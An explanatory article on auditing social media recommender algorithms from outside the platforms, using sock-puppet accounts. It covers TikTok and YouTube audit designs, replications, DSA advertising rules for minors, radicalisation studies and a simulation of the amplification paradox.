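# Auditing platform algorithms with synthetic users and learned models

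## What a platform audit is and what a test scenario specifies

A platform audit tests the algorithms that an online service uses to select what each user sees. Social networks, video services and search engines all run such algorithms. Auditors include academic researchers, journalists, campaign groups and the firms that platforms hire to meet legal duties. Most outside auditors cannot read the platform's code, so they supply inputs, often the behaviour of accounts they control, and draw conclusions from the outputs. Researchers call this a black-box audit. The method developed from field experiments on discrimination in which, for example, two applicants who differ only in race apply for the same flat and the investigator compares the replies.

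### How a recommender ranks, and what outsiders can see

A recommender system is a program that chooses the items in a feed or list of suggestions. Typically, when a user opens the app, the program gathers candidate items from a large stock, estimates how likely the user is to watch, like or share each one, combines those estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring items first. The estimates draw on the user's attributes, such as a declared age or a location inferred from the internet connection, and on the user's past activity. *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), from the Berlin research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, notes that recommenders also use other users' reactions, so one person's feed depends on many people whom no auditor controls.

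An outsider has to find out by experiment how much each input counts. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) describes one such experiment on TikTok, in which researchers ran twin profiles that differed in language, location or engagement with videos. Following a creator changed the recommendations more than anything else they tried.

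Companies keep their code, trained models and user logs as trade secrets, so independent auditors rarely get more than black-box access, the ability to supply inputs and observe outputs. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) formalizes this access as the ability to run the filtering algorithm on any chosen inputs, including those of hypothetical people, and see the resulting feeds. Auditors of a live platform have much less access, because they can't enter a user's characteristics and history directly. To see the feed of a 60-year-old who has watched 200 gardening videos, someone has to open an account, declare that age and play the videos.

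### Where the evidence comes from

An auditor can study what a platform shows people by observing real users or by running sock puppets, which are accounts that researchers control with software. Researchers can vary one attribute of a sock puppet and keep everything else the same, but these bots may behave so differently from people that researchers learn little from their feeds about what real users see. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran hundreds of these bots on TikTok, and one that lingered on sad videos was receiving a stream of depressing content in under 30 minutes. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and found no such "rabbit hole", according to AlgorithmWatch. The bots may have behaved differently, or TikTok may have changed in the meantime, and it is hard to tell which from outside the company.

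Auditors can study real behaviour by recruiting users, who install a browser extension that records what they see or carry out set tasks on their own accounts. However, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that the algorithm's contribution is hard to isolate because auditors can neither fully observe nor control the preferences and past exposures that people bring with them.

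Data donation relies on records of past platform use. European data protection law entitles users to a copy of the records a platform holds on them, and some users share that copy with researchers. The records are authentic and can come from many people, though volunteers may differ from other users.

The best causal evidence comes from experiments that platforms run on their own users. In 2021 Twitter published a randomised experiment on several million accounts. Twitter's ranked timeline favoured content from right-wing parties in six of the seven countries studied, all but Germany. No outsider could have matched that sample, but the company decides whether to run such an experiment and whether to publish the result.

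Regulators want independent tests because oversight long depended, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Risky business*, on what platforms chose to disclose. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, now requires services with more than 45 million users in the EU to undergo and pay for an independent audit every year. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), auditors should test the algorithms in simulated environments or on the live service.

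Platforms must give Article 37 auditors data, staff time and access to test environments, so these auditors are not limited to black-box methods. They have not always made full use of this access. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from late 2024, and finds that the auditors relied heavily on documents, settings and interface checks. TikTok's auditors acknowledged that they could not establish whether users' choices had properly changed the recommendations throughout the audit period. Black-box audits can test such questions over weeks without the platform's cooperation, though they cannot assess a company's governance or security.

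### The six parts of an audit scenario

Before a sock puppet can run, somebody has to define its identity and behavior. The full specification of one test is called an audit scenario. *Audit scenario co-creation methods* (2026), from the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava, divides a scenario into six parts. The table fills in these parts for an invented audit of whether antivaccine videos reach different age groups differently. Most of the quantities come from audits that researchers at the institute have run.

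| Part | What it settles | Antivaccine example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the auditor wants to find out | Does YouTube recommend antivaccine videos more often to some age groups than to others with the same habits? |
| Platform | Which service, and which of its algorithms | YouTube's home page and the suggestions beside a playing video |
| User profiles | Who the simulated users are | 40 accounts, ten in each of four adult age groups, all in one country, with no stated gender and a shared interest in antivaccine claims |
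| Actions | What each account does | Search for five vaccine phrases and watch 25 antivaccine videos; from then on, watch recommended antivaccine videos to the end and skip the rest |
| Measurements | What the auditor records and computes | Every recommended video, with a label for its stance on vaccines, and an average score for each age group |
| Timetable | When each step happens | One day of preparation, one day's pause, then an hour a day for 15 days, with all accounts running at the same times |

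Age, gender and location are easy to convey to the platform. The auditor enters the first two in the registration form and sets the location with a proxy server, which relays the account's traffic through another country. Interests are harder because the account has to express them through behaviour. KInIT therefore splits the work into four phases: a login, a seeding phase in which the account builds up a history, an interaction phase in which the auditor collects the recommendations, and a cleanup that removes the account and reverses its likes. A profile may also need to specify a stance on a topic, because someone who watches vaccine videos to rebut them has the same interest as someone who believes them, but perhaps ought to get a different feed.

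Each part limits what the others can show. In *Black-box Audit of YouTube's Video Recommendation*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues describe an audit from March 2021 that is close to the example. Their bots watched up to 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then up to 40 debunking it. After every second video they searched for five set phrases, waiting 20 minutes after each search so that it would not affect the next. Vaccines were one of five topics, with ten runs for each. Antivaccine videos made up 8% of the vaccine recommendations, up from 1% in a study using 2019 data, and debunking videos made up 9%, down from 29%. The audit could not have detected differences between age groups, because every account had the same birth date, 6 June 1990. That was sound practice for the researchers' own question, since it kept age from affecting the results. An audit of age differences would have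 to vary the birth date and keep everything else the same.

Measurements need as much care. Tomlein and colleagues gave each video a value of 1 if it promoted the false claim, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it debunked it. For recommendations they took the plain average. For search results, where people look mostly at the top of the page, they used a weighted score:

score = [x₁·n + x₂·(n − 1) + … + xₙ·1] / [n(n + 1)/2]

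Here n is the number of results and xᵣ is the value of the video in position r. If the first of three results promotes the claim, the second is neutral and the third debunks it, the plain average is 0. The weighted score is (1·3 + 0·2 − 1·1)/6, or about 0.33, because the promoting video ranks first.

What the auditor counts as advertising can also reverse the finding. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok that KInIT summarises, compared four accounts posing as minors with four posing as adults, in pairs with identical interests, for an hour a day over ten days. European law forbids using profiling to target advertisements at minors. TikTok appeared to comply when the researchers counted only formal advertisements, which companies buy from it directly. When they also counted influencers' promotions, many of which were unlabelled, they found that commercial content followed the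 minors' interests closely, more closely than formal advertisements followed the adults' interests.

### Notation and the feedback loop

A little notation, from Morosini and colleagues, makes it easier to state what a given audit holds fixed and what it varies. Let S stand for an account's platform-visible signals, such as its declared age. Let Z be an item the platform shows and B the action the account takes on it. The interaction history H is the list of all such pairs so far. The platform is an unknown rule A that turns signals and history into a probability distribution over items, and the next item is a random draw from that distribution:

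Zₜ ~ A(S, Hₜ₋₁)

The simulated user is a behaviour policy, π, which turns the item into a distribution over actions:

Bₜ ~ π(Zₜ)

In the vaccine example, S contains the birth date, and π is the rule "watch antivaccine videos to the end, skip everything else". This rule is deterministic, but a policy can also include chance, for instance by randomly skipping one in five relevant videos.

The auditor reduces each account's whole run to an outcome Y, say the share of its recommendations that are antivaccine. The effect of changing the signal from s₀ to s₁ while the behaviour policy stays the same is then a difference of two expected values:

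Δ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Suppose accounts with a declared age of 20 receive 12 antivaccine videos per hundred on average, and accounts with the same policy but a declared age of 60 receive 8. The difference of four percentage points is the platform's response to declared age. A comparison between real 20-year-olds and real 60-year-olds would show what each generation actually sees, but it would mix the platform's response to declared age with the effects of the two groups' different habits.

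The model simplifies by treating A as fixed, whereas on a real service new videos arrive, other users react to them and engineers update the ranking. π also depends only on the current item, so it cannot represent a user who tires of vaccine videos after the tenth one.

Each rule's output affects the other. When the account watches a video that questions vaccine safety, the action enters H, and the distribution for the next draw may then favour similar videos. If the account watches those as well, the distribution shifts further towards them. Chance matters a great deal early on. Of two accounts with identical signals and policies, one may get a vaccine video among its first ten items while the other gets only cooking videos, and their feeds can then diverge. Comparing one 20-year-old account with one 60-year-old account therefore cannot establish an effect of age, however different their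 feeds look. The auditor needs several accounts of each kind to check whether the difference between the groups exceeds the usual variation within them.

Nobody can run a test twice on the same account, because the first run leaves a history behind and the second therefore starts from a different history H, which makes it a test of a different input. Tomlein and colleagues had their bots clear the YouTube history at the end of each run so that the accounts could be reused. This is reasonable, but an outsider cannot confirm that the platform discarded everything it had inferred. A fresh account avoids the leftover history, but the stock of videos and the behaviour of other users will have changed by the time it starts. Auditors therefore usually run the accounts at the same time, as the TikTok researchers did with each pair of minor and adult accounts.

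### How many tests there are

Even a modest plan produces a very large number of possible tests. Four age groups, two genders, ten locations, five topics and two stances combine into 4 × 2 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 800 types of user. With four accounts of each type to allow for chance, the auditor needs 3,200 accounts, each with its own email address and internet connection.

Actions add far more combinations. If each account sees 20 videos and either skips, watches, likes or follows the creator of each one, there are 4²⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. Across the 800 types, the total is about 880 trillion. A thousand accounts, each completing one sequence an hour without a break, would need about 100 million years to run them all.

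The figure is too high in that many of the sequences differ trivially and many others describe behaviour that no person would show. It is also too low, because every action can change which video comes next, so the 20 videos are not fixed, and because 20 short videos may fill only a few minutes of an evening. Either way, an auditor can run only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and most auditors have chosen them by hand. Morosini and colleagues deployed 1,120 accounts on X, built from 14 user descriptions. KInIT's audit of polarising topics on TikTok used 68 accounts, all with a declared age between 18 and 24 and all connecting from the United States.

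## What hand-written scenarios leave out

Critics say that hand-written scenarios cover few kinds of user and behaviour, that their findings go out of date as the platform changes, and that their results depend on design choices the auditor could easily have made differently. Published work now makes it possible to test all three criticisms, because researchers have rerun a well-known TikTok audit after three and a half years and varied the settings of a YouTube audit one at a time.

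### A typical script

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, tested which user actions change the "For You" feed, the stream of recommended videos that users see when they open TikTok. In the summer of 2021, they ran pairs of accounts at the same time. The active account performed one kind of action, such as liking posts, while its control scrolled through the same number of posts without reacting. Each experiment had about 20 runs, usually of about 90 posts each. If the two feeds diverged faster than those of two passive accounts, the researchers attributed the extra divergence to the action.

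In several experiments the active account had to choose which posts to like or watch for longer. Its behaviour policy π was only a hashtag rule written by the researchers. They gave one account a list of 24 hashtags, including "food", "euro2020", "film", "minecraft", "dog" and "kitten". The account reacted to any post with at least one of them and scrolled past the rest.

Following creators had the largest effect. The share of posts that differed between the two accounts rose by an average of 1.59 percentage points per run when one of them followed creators, 0.98 when it watched some videos for longer and 0.92 when it liked posts. It rose by 0.59 points when neither account did anything. The effects of watching and liking were so close that their order differs between the paper's abstract and its results.

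### Few users and few behaviours

A synthetic user that likes videos based on their hashtags behaves oddly. It likes a football clip that somebody tagged "food" to attract viewers, ignores an untagged cooking video, and never loses interest in kitten videos, however many it sees.

The choice of hashtags also limited what Boeker and Urman could detect. When they defined an account by a few very common hashtags, its feed hardly differed from the control account's, perhaps because popular posts reach everybody anyway. They suggested testing rarer interests in future. Their audit shows how TikTok treated accounts with mass-market tastes, but TikTok might have treated an account with a niche interest, such as beekeeping, differently.

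Newer scripts are better at recognising what a video is about. The bots in KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) pass each video's description and transcript to a language model, which labels the topic and the stance. On 350 hand-labelled test videos, the best model identified the topic correctly 95 to 98% of the time, depending on the subject. The bot then follows a fixed rule. In the institute's audit of polarising topics, an account watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched its topic and stance, and skipped videos on the opposing side within a second or two. Liking every matching video is still unrealistic, because few people like everything they agree with.

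Low coverage matters only if the users an auditor left out would have produced different results. Boeker and Urman found some evidence that they would. Feeds diverged faster when accounts used hashtags to choose which videos to watch for longer than when they chose at random. If even this change in behaviour affects the outcome, an auditor can't assume that untested users would get the same result. But the comparison covers only two ways of choosing videos, and it doesn't show whether a wider range of users would change the ranking of following, watching and liking.

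### The same audit three and a half years later

In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues at KInIT repeated the experiments for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). They ran 17 scenarios, numbered S0 to S16, each pairing a new "personalised" account with a control that ran at the same time. Each account went through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. Unless the table shows otherwise, both accounts connected from the United States and watched every video to the end or for two minutes, whichever came first.

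| Scenarios | Personalised account | Control account |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No special behaviour, to measure random variation | The same |
| S1–S4 | Connected from Germany, France, Romania or Ukraine | Connected from the United States |
| S5–S7 | Watched 25 random videos per session for 50%, 75% or 100% of their length, and the rest for 25% | Watched 25% of every video |
| S8 | Watched 25 random videos per session twice through | Watched every video once |
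| S9 | Watched videos with any of 34 hashtags for 50% of their length, and the rest for 25% | Watched 25% of every video |
| S10–S11 | Watched videos with those hashtags two or four times through | Watched every video once |
| S12 | Liked ten random videos per session | Liked nothing |
| S13 | Liked videos with any of the 34 hashtags | Liked nothing |
| S14 | Liked videos by the 30 most popular creators | Liked nothing |
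| S15–S16 | Followed five or ten random creators per session | Followed nobody |

The team ran S10, S11, S13 and S14 twice, with fresh accounts, and the repeats agreed.

The work took about nine person-months. The original code lacked essential parts, such as a description of the database, which the team had to reconstruct. The team also wanted to repeat an audit by Vombatkere and colleagues, but its code was no longer accessible. TikTok had redesigned its web pages since 2021 and changed them several times more during the study. Advertisements now made up about one item in four and livestreams one in 20. Some hashtags were also out of date, so the team dropped "euro2020", the name of a football tournament, and replaced "gta5" with "gta6".

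The ranking of actions also changed. Mosnar and colleagues concluded that watching had become the strongest signal, ahead of following, and that liking had an effect only when the account chose videos according to set interests. They based this on comparing the first 125 videos with the last 125. When an account watched some videos for longer, its feed became less similar to the control's, by 2.06% if it chose the videos at random and by 1.35% if it chose them by hashtag. When it liked or followed, the similarity stayed about the same or rose. Watching a video twice had little more effect than watching it once, but watching it four times through had a marked effect.

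Shifts of one or two per cent are weak evidence for a ranking, and TikTok may not have registered likes and follows that the bots made through its website. The videos, hashtags, session lengths and measures had all changed as well, so the different results don't establish that TikTok changed the weight it gives to each action. Mosnar and colleagues even found that some earlier designs had accounts watch the videos that supposedly interested them for less time than the others. The replication is a good reason not to rely on the 2021 ranking today, but we can't tell from it why the ranking no longer holds.

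The Finnish attempt to repeat the Wall Street Journal's TikTok experiment is a clearer case of a scenario going out of date. The newspaper's bot had watched videos with tags such as "sad" twice and all others once, and after 224 videos, 93% of what it received was about depression. Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, found little or no personalisation in Finland for this or any other interest. In December 2021, five months after the newspaper published its findings, TikTok had announced that it was testing ways to avoid showing long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. Aarne thinks a change to the recommender most likely explains the difference. Aarne's result has not held everywhere either, since KInIT later observed strong personalisation in its audit of polarising topics, which used American accounts.

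However, results from a thousand varied accounts would go out of date just as fast as results from hand-written scripts, because the platform changes regardless of how the auditor chose the accounts. The particular weakness of scripts is the work of rerunning them, since somebody has to revise the hashtags and repair the code. Nine person-months is a lot of work for a result that may be out of date within a year. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* cites the work of rerunning scripts, and the difficulty of moving them between platforms, as reasons to automate.

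### How much depends on the design

Mosnar and colleagues also report that two identical accounts now see much less similar feeds. They put the similarity at 10%, against 35% in the original audit, and infer that TikTok's recommendations have become far more diverse. But the two figures measure different things. Boeker and Urman's 35% is an overlap of posts: of all the posts that either account saw, about 35% appeared in both feeds. For the 10%, Mosnar and colleagues compared hashtags. They took every possible pair of one video from each feed, divided the number of hashtags the two videos shared by the number of different hashtags on the two together, and averaged the results. If P₁ and P₂ are the sets of posts in the two feeds and h(v) is the set of hashtags on video v, the measures are:

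overlap of posts = |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁ ∪ P₂|

hashtag similarity = average of |h(v) ∩ h(w)| / |h(v) ∪ h(w)| over all pairs of v in P₁ and w in P₂

The apparent fall from 35% to 10% is not evidence that feeds have become more diverse, because post overlap and hashtag similarity are different measures. If two accounts see the same 250 videos, and no two of these videos share a hashtag, the post overlap is 100% but the hashtag similarity is only 0.4%, because each video matches only itself in the other feed. A better comparison for the 10% is the similarity among the videos in a single account's feed, which was about 20% on the same measure. The paper also gives inconsistent baselines for the similarity between American control accounts: 11% on average, with a maximum of 28%, in one place and 25 to 38% in another.

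The choice of measure also changed the apparent effect of location. On the strict hashtag measure, the American controls were 25 to 38% similar to one another, while most comparisons involving accounts in other countries gave figures about a tenth as high. (The German account was closer to the Americans, but it completed fewer sessions.) The team then tried a lenient measure, which treats two videos as completely similar if they share a hashtag or if a hashtag on one contains a hashtag on the other, as "cutecat" contains "cat". On this measure, the American accounts were 80 to 90% similar to one another, and most comparisons involving other countries gave about 65%, which is only about a quarter lower.

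Both measures are biased. The strict one treats a French video tagged "chat" as having nothing in common with an American video tagged "cat", so differences of language look like differences of content. The lenient one matches "cat" with "education". Location probably does matter, as Boeker and Urman also found, but these data don't show how much.

Even the ranking of actions depends on the measure. Mosnar and colleagues also looked at play counts, reasoning that a personalised feed contains more niche videos, which have fewer plays. Average popularity fell by 67% for accounts that liked or followed at random, compared with 18% for their controls. It fell by 2% for accounts that watched random videos for longer, compared with 38% for their controls. Liking and following would therefore rank above watching for longer on this measure.

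In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) tested audit design choices one at a time. Their bots watched 32 training videos and a seed video, then followed the recommendations from the seed ten steps deep, recording at least 40 suggestions at each step. The researchers ran crawls with different settings at the same time and checked whether they differed from each other more than crawls with identical settings did. The table shows this extra difference, measured in average views of the recommended videos. They detected no effect where the interval includes zero.

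| Design choice | Extra difference, millions of views | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Popular or obscure seed video, after popular training videos | 1.51 | 0.73 to 2.31 |
| Popular or obscure seed video, after obscure training videos | 2.87 | 2.68 to 3.05 |
| Popular or obscure training videos, with a popular seed | 0.84 | 0.34 to 1.33 |
| Popular or obscure training videos, with an obscure seed | 1.82 | 1.46 to 2.19 |
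| Clearing the watch history or keeping it | 2.65 | 1.82 to 3.46 |
| First or tenth step of the crawl | 5.86 | 5.04 to 6.67 |
| Logging in or only keeping cookies | 0.05 | −0.90 to 0.99 |
| Clicking on a video or loading its address | 0.02 | −0.59 to 0.64 |
| Watching 100% or 50% of each video | −0.29 | −0.86 to 0.28 |
| Watching 50% or 25% | −1.03 | −3.52 to 1.53 |
| Watching 25% or 10% | −0.85 | −2.10 to 0.43 |

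Several of the choices that require the most effort from auditors made no detectable difference. A logged-in account received much the same recommendations as a browser that only kept YouTube's cookies, the small files a site uses to recognise a returning visitor. Watching videos to the end had no clear benefit over watching part of them.

The choice of videos mattered far more. Replacing one seed video changed the popularity of later recommendations by 1.5 to 2.9 million views, while replacing all 32 training videos changed it by 0.8 to 1.8 million. Crawl depth had the largest effect, with recommendations averaging 13.7 million views at the first step and 6 million at the tenth. An auditor might report that YouTube promotes hits or that it leads people towards obscure videos, depending on when they stopped the crawl. Clearing the history also changed the recommendations, which gives some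 support to Tomlein and colleagues' practice of reusing accounts.

The null results are uncertain because most of these comparisons rest on four crawls per setting, and the interval for watching 50% or 25% of each video is wide enough to include a sizeable effect. The results also may not apply to TikTok, where Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time mattered a great deal. YouTube's videos are often much longer, and Chandio and colleagues suspect that a video counts after about 30 seconds of viewing, which may explain the difference.

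Chandio and colleagues' experiment may also help explain why published audits disagree. Haroon and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues had earlier reached opposite conclusions about whether YouTube's recommendations lean left or right. The two teams differed in how they maintained their accounts, how much of each video they watched and which seed videos they chose. The experiment's figures make the seed videos a more likely cause of the disagreement than the watch time.

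The complaint about arbitrary design applies to some choices but not others, and auditors have to run tests to find out which. Using many seed videos instead of one would reduce the problem, but Mosnar and colleagues could not have worked out which measure of similarity to use by adding more users or seeds.

### A narrow script for a narrow question

Much of this criticism does not apply when an audit concerns one rule, one group of users and one outcome. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether TikTok treats a declared age of 16 differently from a declared age of 21 needs two accounts that behave identically. A crude script can easily produce them, and the accounts do not have to behave like real teenagers.

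Article 28(2) of the Digital Services Act bans profiled advertising to users whom a platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. Solarova and colleagues found that the official auditors had checked this rule inconsistently. *The DSA's Blind Spot* tested compliance with it on the live feed.

Each of its four pairs consisted of a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21, who had the same gender and shared an interest in beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. The small age gap was meant to keep generational differences in taste out of the comparison. All eight accounts connected from Germany in December 2025 and followed the same rule, which was to watch, like and bookmark any video on the assigned interest and skip the rest.

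Article 28(2) covers only formal advertisements, because the Act defines an advertisement as content the platform is paid to promote. The researchers divided all other promotions into disclosed advertisements, which the creator or brand has labelled, and undisclosed ones.

To measure profiling, the researchers calculated the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest. Some beauty advertisements reach everybody, however, so they subtracted a baseline taken from accounts of the same age group with other interests:

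profiling effect = (matching advertisements / all advertisements, for this account) − (advertisements on the same topic / all advertisements, for same-age accounts with other interests)

The adult fitness account received 301 formal advertisements, of which 58 (19.3%) were about fitness. The other adult accounts received 214, of which 19 (8.9%) were about fitness. The profiling effect is the difference, 10.4 percentage points.

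| Account | Formal: matching / all | Formal: effect, points | Disclosed and undisclosed: matching / all | Disclosed and undisclosed: effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 / 21 | −23.8 | 136 / 148 | +86.3 |
| Beauty, adult | 2 / 6 | +16.4 | 154 / 240 | +60.5 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 / 0 | none measurable | 40 / 45 | +83.7 |
| Fitness, adult | 58 / 301 | +10.4 | 214 / 233 | +67.2 |
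| Gaming, minor | 3 / 7 | +33.3 | 41 / 44 | +93.2 |
| Gaming, adult | 49 / 208 | +14.4 | 82 / 93 | +87.3 |

The table combines disclosed and undisclosed advertisements because creators rarely used the disclosure label. The three minors saw 14 disclosed advertisements, 13 of which matched their interests, and 223 undisclosed ones, 204 of which matched. The results come from six accounts. The politics pair is missing because its feeds filled up with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which even human annotators struggled to classify.

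For promotions outside the formal system, the effect is so large on every account that neither chance nor a few labelling errors could plausibly explain it. It is large for adults too, so the type of advertisement matters more than the user's age. This may simply be because an account that likes every beauty video gets more beauty videos, many of which are promotions. To find out whether TikTok tailors promotions more closely than other posts, the researchers would have to make the same calculation for non-commercial videos. Their argument for changing the law holds either way, since minors still receive promotions that match the interests the platform has inferred.

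The evidence that TikTok complies with Article 28(2) is much weaker, because the three minors saw only 28 formal advertisements between them. The gaming minor's effect of 33 points is the largest in its column, and the paper marks it as statistically significant. But it rests on three matching advertisements out of seven, too few for the researchers to draw a conclusion. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better than the test they used, gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The audit found no consistent profiling of minors in formal advertising, but it could easily have missed some.

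The audit also used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it can't separate the effect of age from chance. The fitness pair suggests a policy of shielding minors, since the adult account received 301 formal advertisements and the minor account none, but in the beauty pair the minor received 21 and the adult six. Significance tests don't solve this problem because they treat each advertisement as independent, when all the advertisements in one feed depend on the same history. Saffari (2026), who audited TikTok in France, Italy and Sweden with accounts aged 13, 16, 19 and 40, reduced the role of chance by using three accounts for each combination of country and age.

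Because Article 28(2) is a prohibition, a small audit is better at finding breaches than at ruling them out. A few clear cases of profiled formal advertising to declared minors would be grounds for an investigation, even if the accounts were not typical. But a clean result is weak evidence about the feeds of millions of real teenagers when it comes from three new accounts, each with a single interest, that all used the desktop website in one country for ten days.

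## Why it matters how simulated users choose

A crude behaviour policy is good enough for testing how TikTok responds to declared age, because both accounts in a pair follow it. But many auditors ask broader questions, such as whether YouTube leads people to extremist videos, and the answers depend on which recommendations the simulated user accepts.

What a system offers, what a user would choose from the offer and what the user ends up consuming can differ a great deal. Suppose a share p of the videos suggested on a page is extremist, and a user is w times as likely to click on one of those as on any other suggestion. The extremist share of the user's clicks is then:

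share consumed = w·p / (w·p + 1 − p)

If one suggestion in ten is extremist, a bot that clicks at random (w = 1) will pick an extremist video 10% of the time. A person who mostly avoids such videos (w = 0.1) will pick one about 1% of the time, and a person who seeks them out (w = 10) about 53% of the time. All three see the same first page, but their later pages will differ because each click enters the interaction history. People also reach videos through searches, subscriptions and links on other sites, so they may watch many videos that the recommender never offered.

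The gap between exposure and consumption also depends on the interface. YouTube's sidebar shows about 20 titles and thumbnails, and users click the one they want. TikTok plays the next video without showing a menu first, so users have watched a few seconds of it before they decide whether to keep watching.

### 100,000 accounts that followed the recommendations

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be among the most powerful radicalising instruments of the century. Early audits seemed to give this some support. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) found that people who had commented only on milder channels later began commenting on channels of the alt-right, a white-nationalist movement. The study also simulated walks through the network of recommendations, but these used no watch history and so could not capture personalisation.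 YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said that people now spent half as much time watching "borderline" videos it had recommended.

In the largest audit, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets in five groups, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 videos from its assigned group for 30 seconds each. The researchers then recorded each puppet's homepage, started it on a randomly chosen seed video and had it follow the "up next" recommendation 20 times, as YouTube's autoplay would.

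To place each video on the political spectrum, they looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The scale runs from −1 to +1, and videos beyond 0.6 in either direction count as very left or very right.

| Measure | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts |
|---|---|---|
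| First homepage recommendation is from the account's own category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| Same, for the first eight homepage recommendations | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| Average slant of own-category videos, start to end of the trail | −0.75 to −0.79 | +0.77 to +0.79 |
| Accounts' total recommendations from "problematic" channels on the trail | 17,374 | 22,146 |

The accounts received many videos that matched their politics, but these videos barely became more extreme along the trail. More worryingly, the share of recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. The accounts encountered about 90,000 of these recommendations in total, an average of less than one each, and 36.1% of the accounts encountered at least one. The list of channels is broad and includes some labelled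 "Socialist" and "Religious Conservative" alongside QAnon and white identitarian ones.

All of these measure what YouTube offers to an account that accepts whatever comes next. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click, and that their results show what would happen if people followed the recommendations.

### What people watched

Two studies of real browsing reached a different conclusion. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The page visited immediately before a far-right video was another YouTube video in 36% of cases and a page outside YouTube in 41%. Far-right videos were no more common late in a session than early on, although they should have been if the recommender was leading people towards them step by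 step.

The researchers treat the 36% as the part that recommendations could explain. But YouTube's homepage, which preceded another 8% of far-right views, also consists largely of recommendations, so a fairer upper limit is about 44%. The browsing records also don't include recommendations that people ignored.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded both the videos people watched on YouTube and the recommendations on each page, using a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed in the second half of 2020. They distinguished "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, from "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as marginalised (Joe Rogan's is the most prominent). They counted how often somebody followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel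 of that type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits, and 3% of participants did it at least once.

People who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came from outside YouTube, only somewhat more than the 41% for other channels.

Chen and colleagues' figures also make it possible to estimate w. Alternative and extremist channels accounted for 54.3% of the recommendations on pages with an extremist video, but 73.8% of the recommendations people followed from those pages. If position on the page made no difference, these viewers were about 2.4 times as likely to click on a recommendation to one of these channels as on any other (w ≈ 2.4). On pages with an alternative video, the shares were 50.3% and 53.7%, so w was only about 1.1, and a bot clicking at random would have behaved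 much as these viewers did. People watching anything else hardly ever followed a recommendation to either type of channel, partly because YouTube hardly ever showed them one.

### The amplification paradox

By 2022, studies had found that bots that followed recommendations got more fringe content, while people mostly reached it in other ways. Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, asked why a recommender that favours extreme content would not drive people to consume it. They built a simulation in which both findings hold.

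The simulation has 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 videos on five topics: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. A utility matrix M gives the value mᵢⱼ of video j to user i. A given user values all videos on a topic equally. Each topic's values follow a bell-like or one-sided curve across the line of users (a scaled beta-binomial distribution), and the curves are narrowest for the far-left and far-right topics. A far-right video is therefore worth a lot to the few users at the right end and almost nothing to everybody else.

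The recommender knows nothing about these values. It sees only a second matrix, S, in which sₖⱼ is 1 if user k has watched video j and 0 otherwise. To score a video for user i, it finds the ten users with the most similar histories and takes a weighted average of whether they watched it:

score(i, j) = Σₖ cos(sᵢ, sₖ)·sₖⱼ / Σₖ cos(sᵢ, sₖ)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two users' histories, which is 0 if they have no videos in common and 1 if they are identical. If a user had only three neighbours, with similarities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a video that the first and third had watched would score 0.7. This method, called collaborative filtering, uses no information about what a video is about.

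In each round, the recommender offers the user 20 unwatched videos. The user picks one either at random, as many audit bots do, or with a probability proportional to the video's utility. The researchers first let all users build up histories by choosing according to utility. They then replaced one user's history at a time with a single video and observed what followed.

When simulated users chose at random, the far-left and far-right shares of their recommendations rose whatever video they started with. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share rose from about 13% in the first round to about 17% in the twentieth. Recommending videos at random would give about 12.5%, the far-right share of the catalogue. A likely reason for the rise is that fans of a niche topic all watch the same few videos, so a couple of random clicks can make a new user look similar to them.

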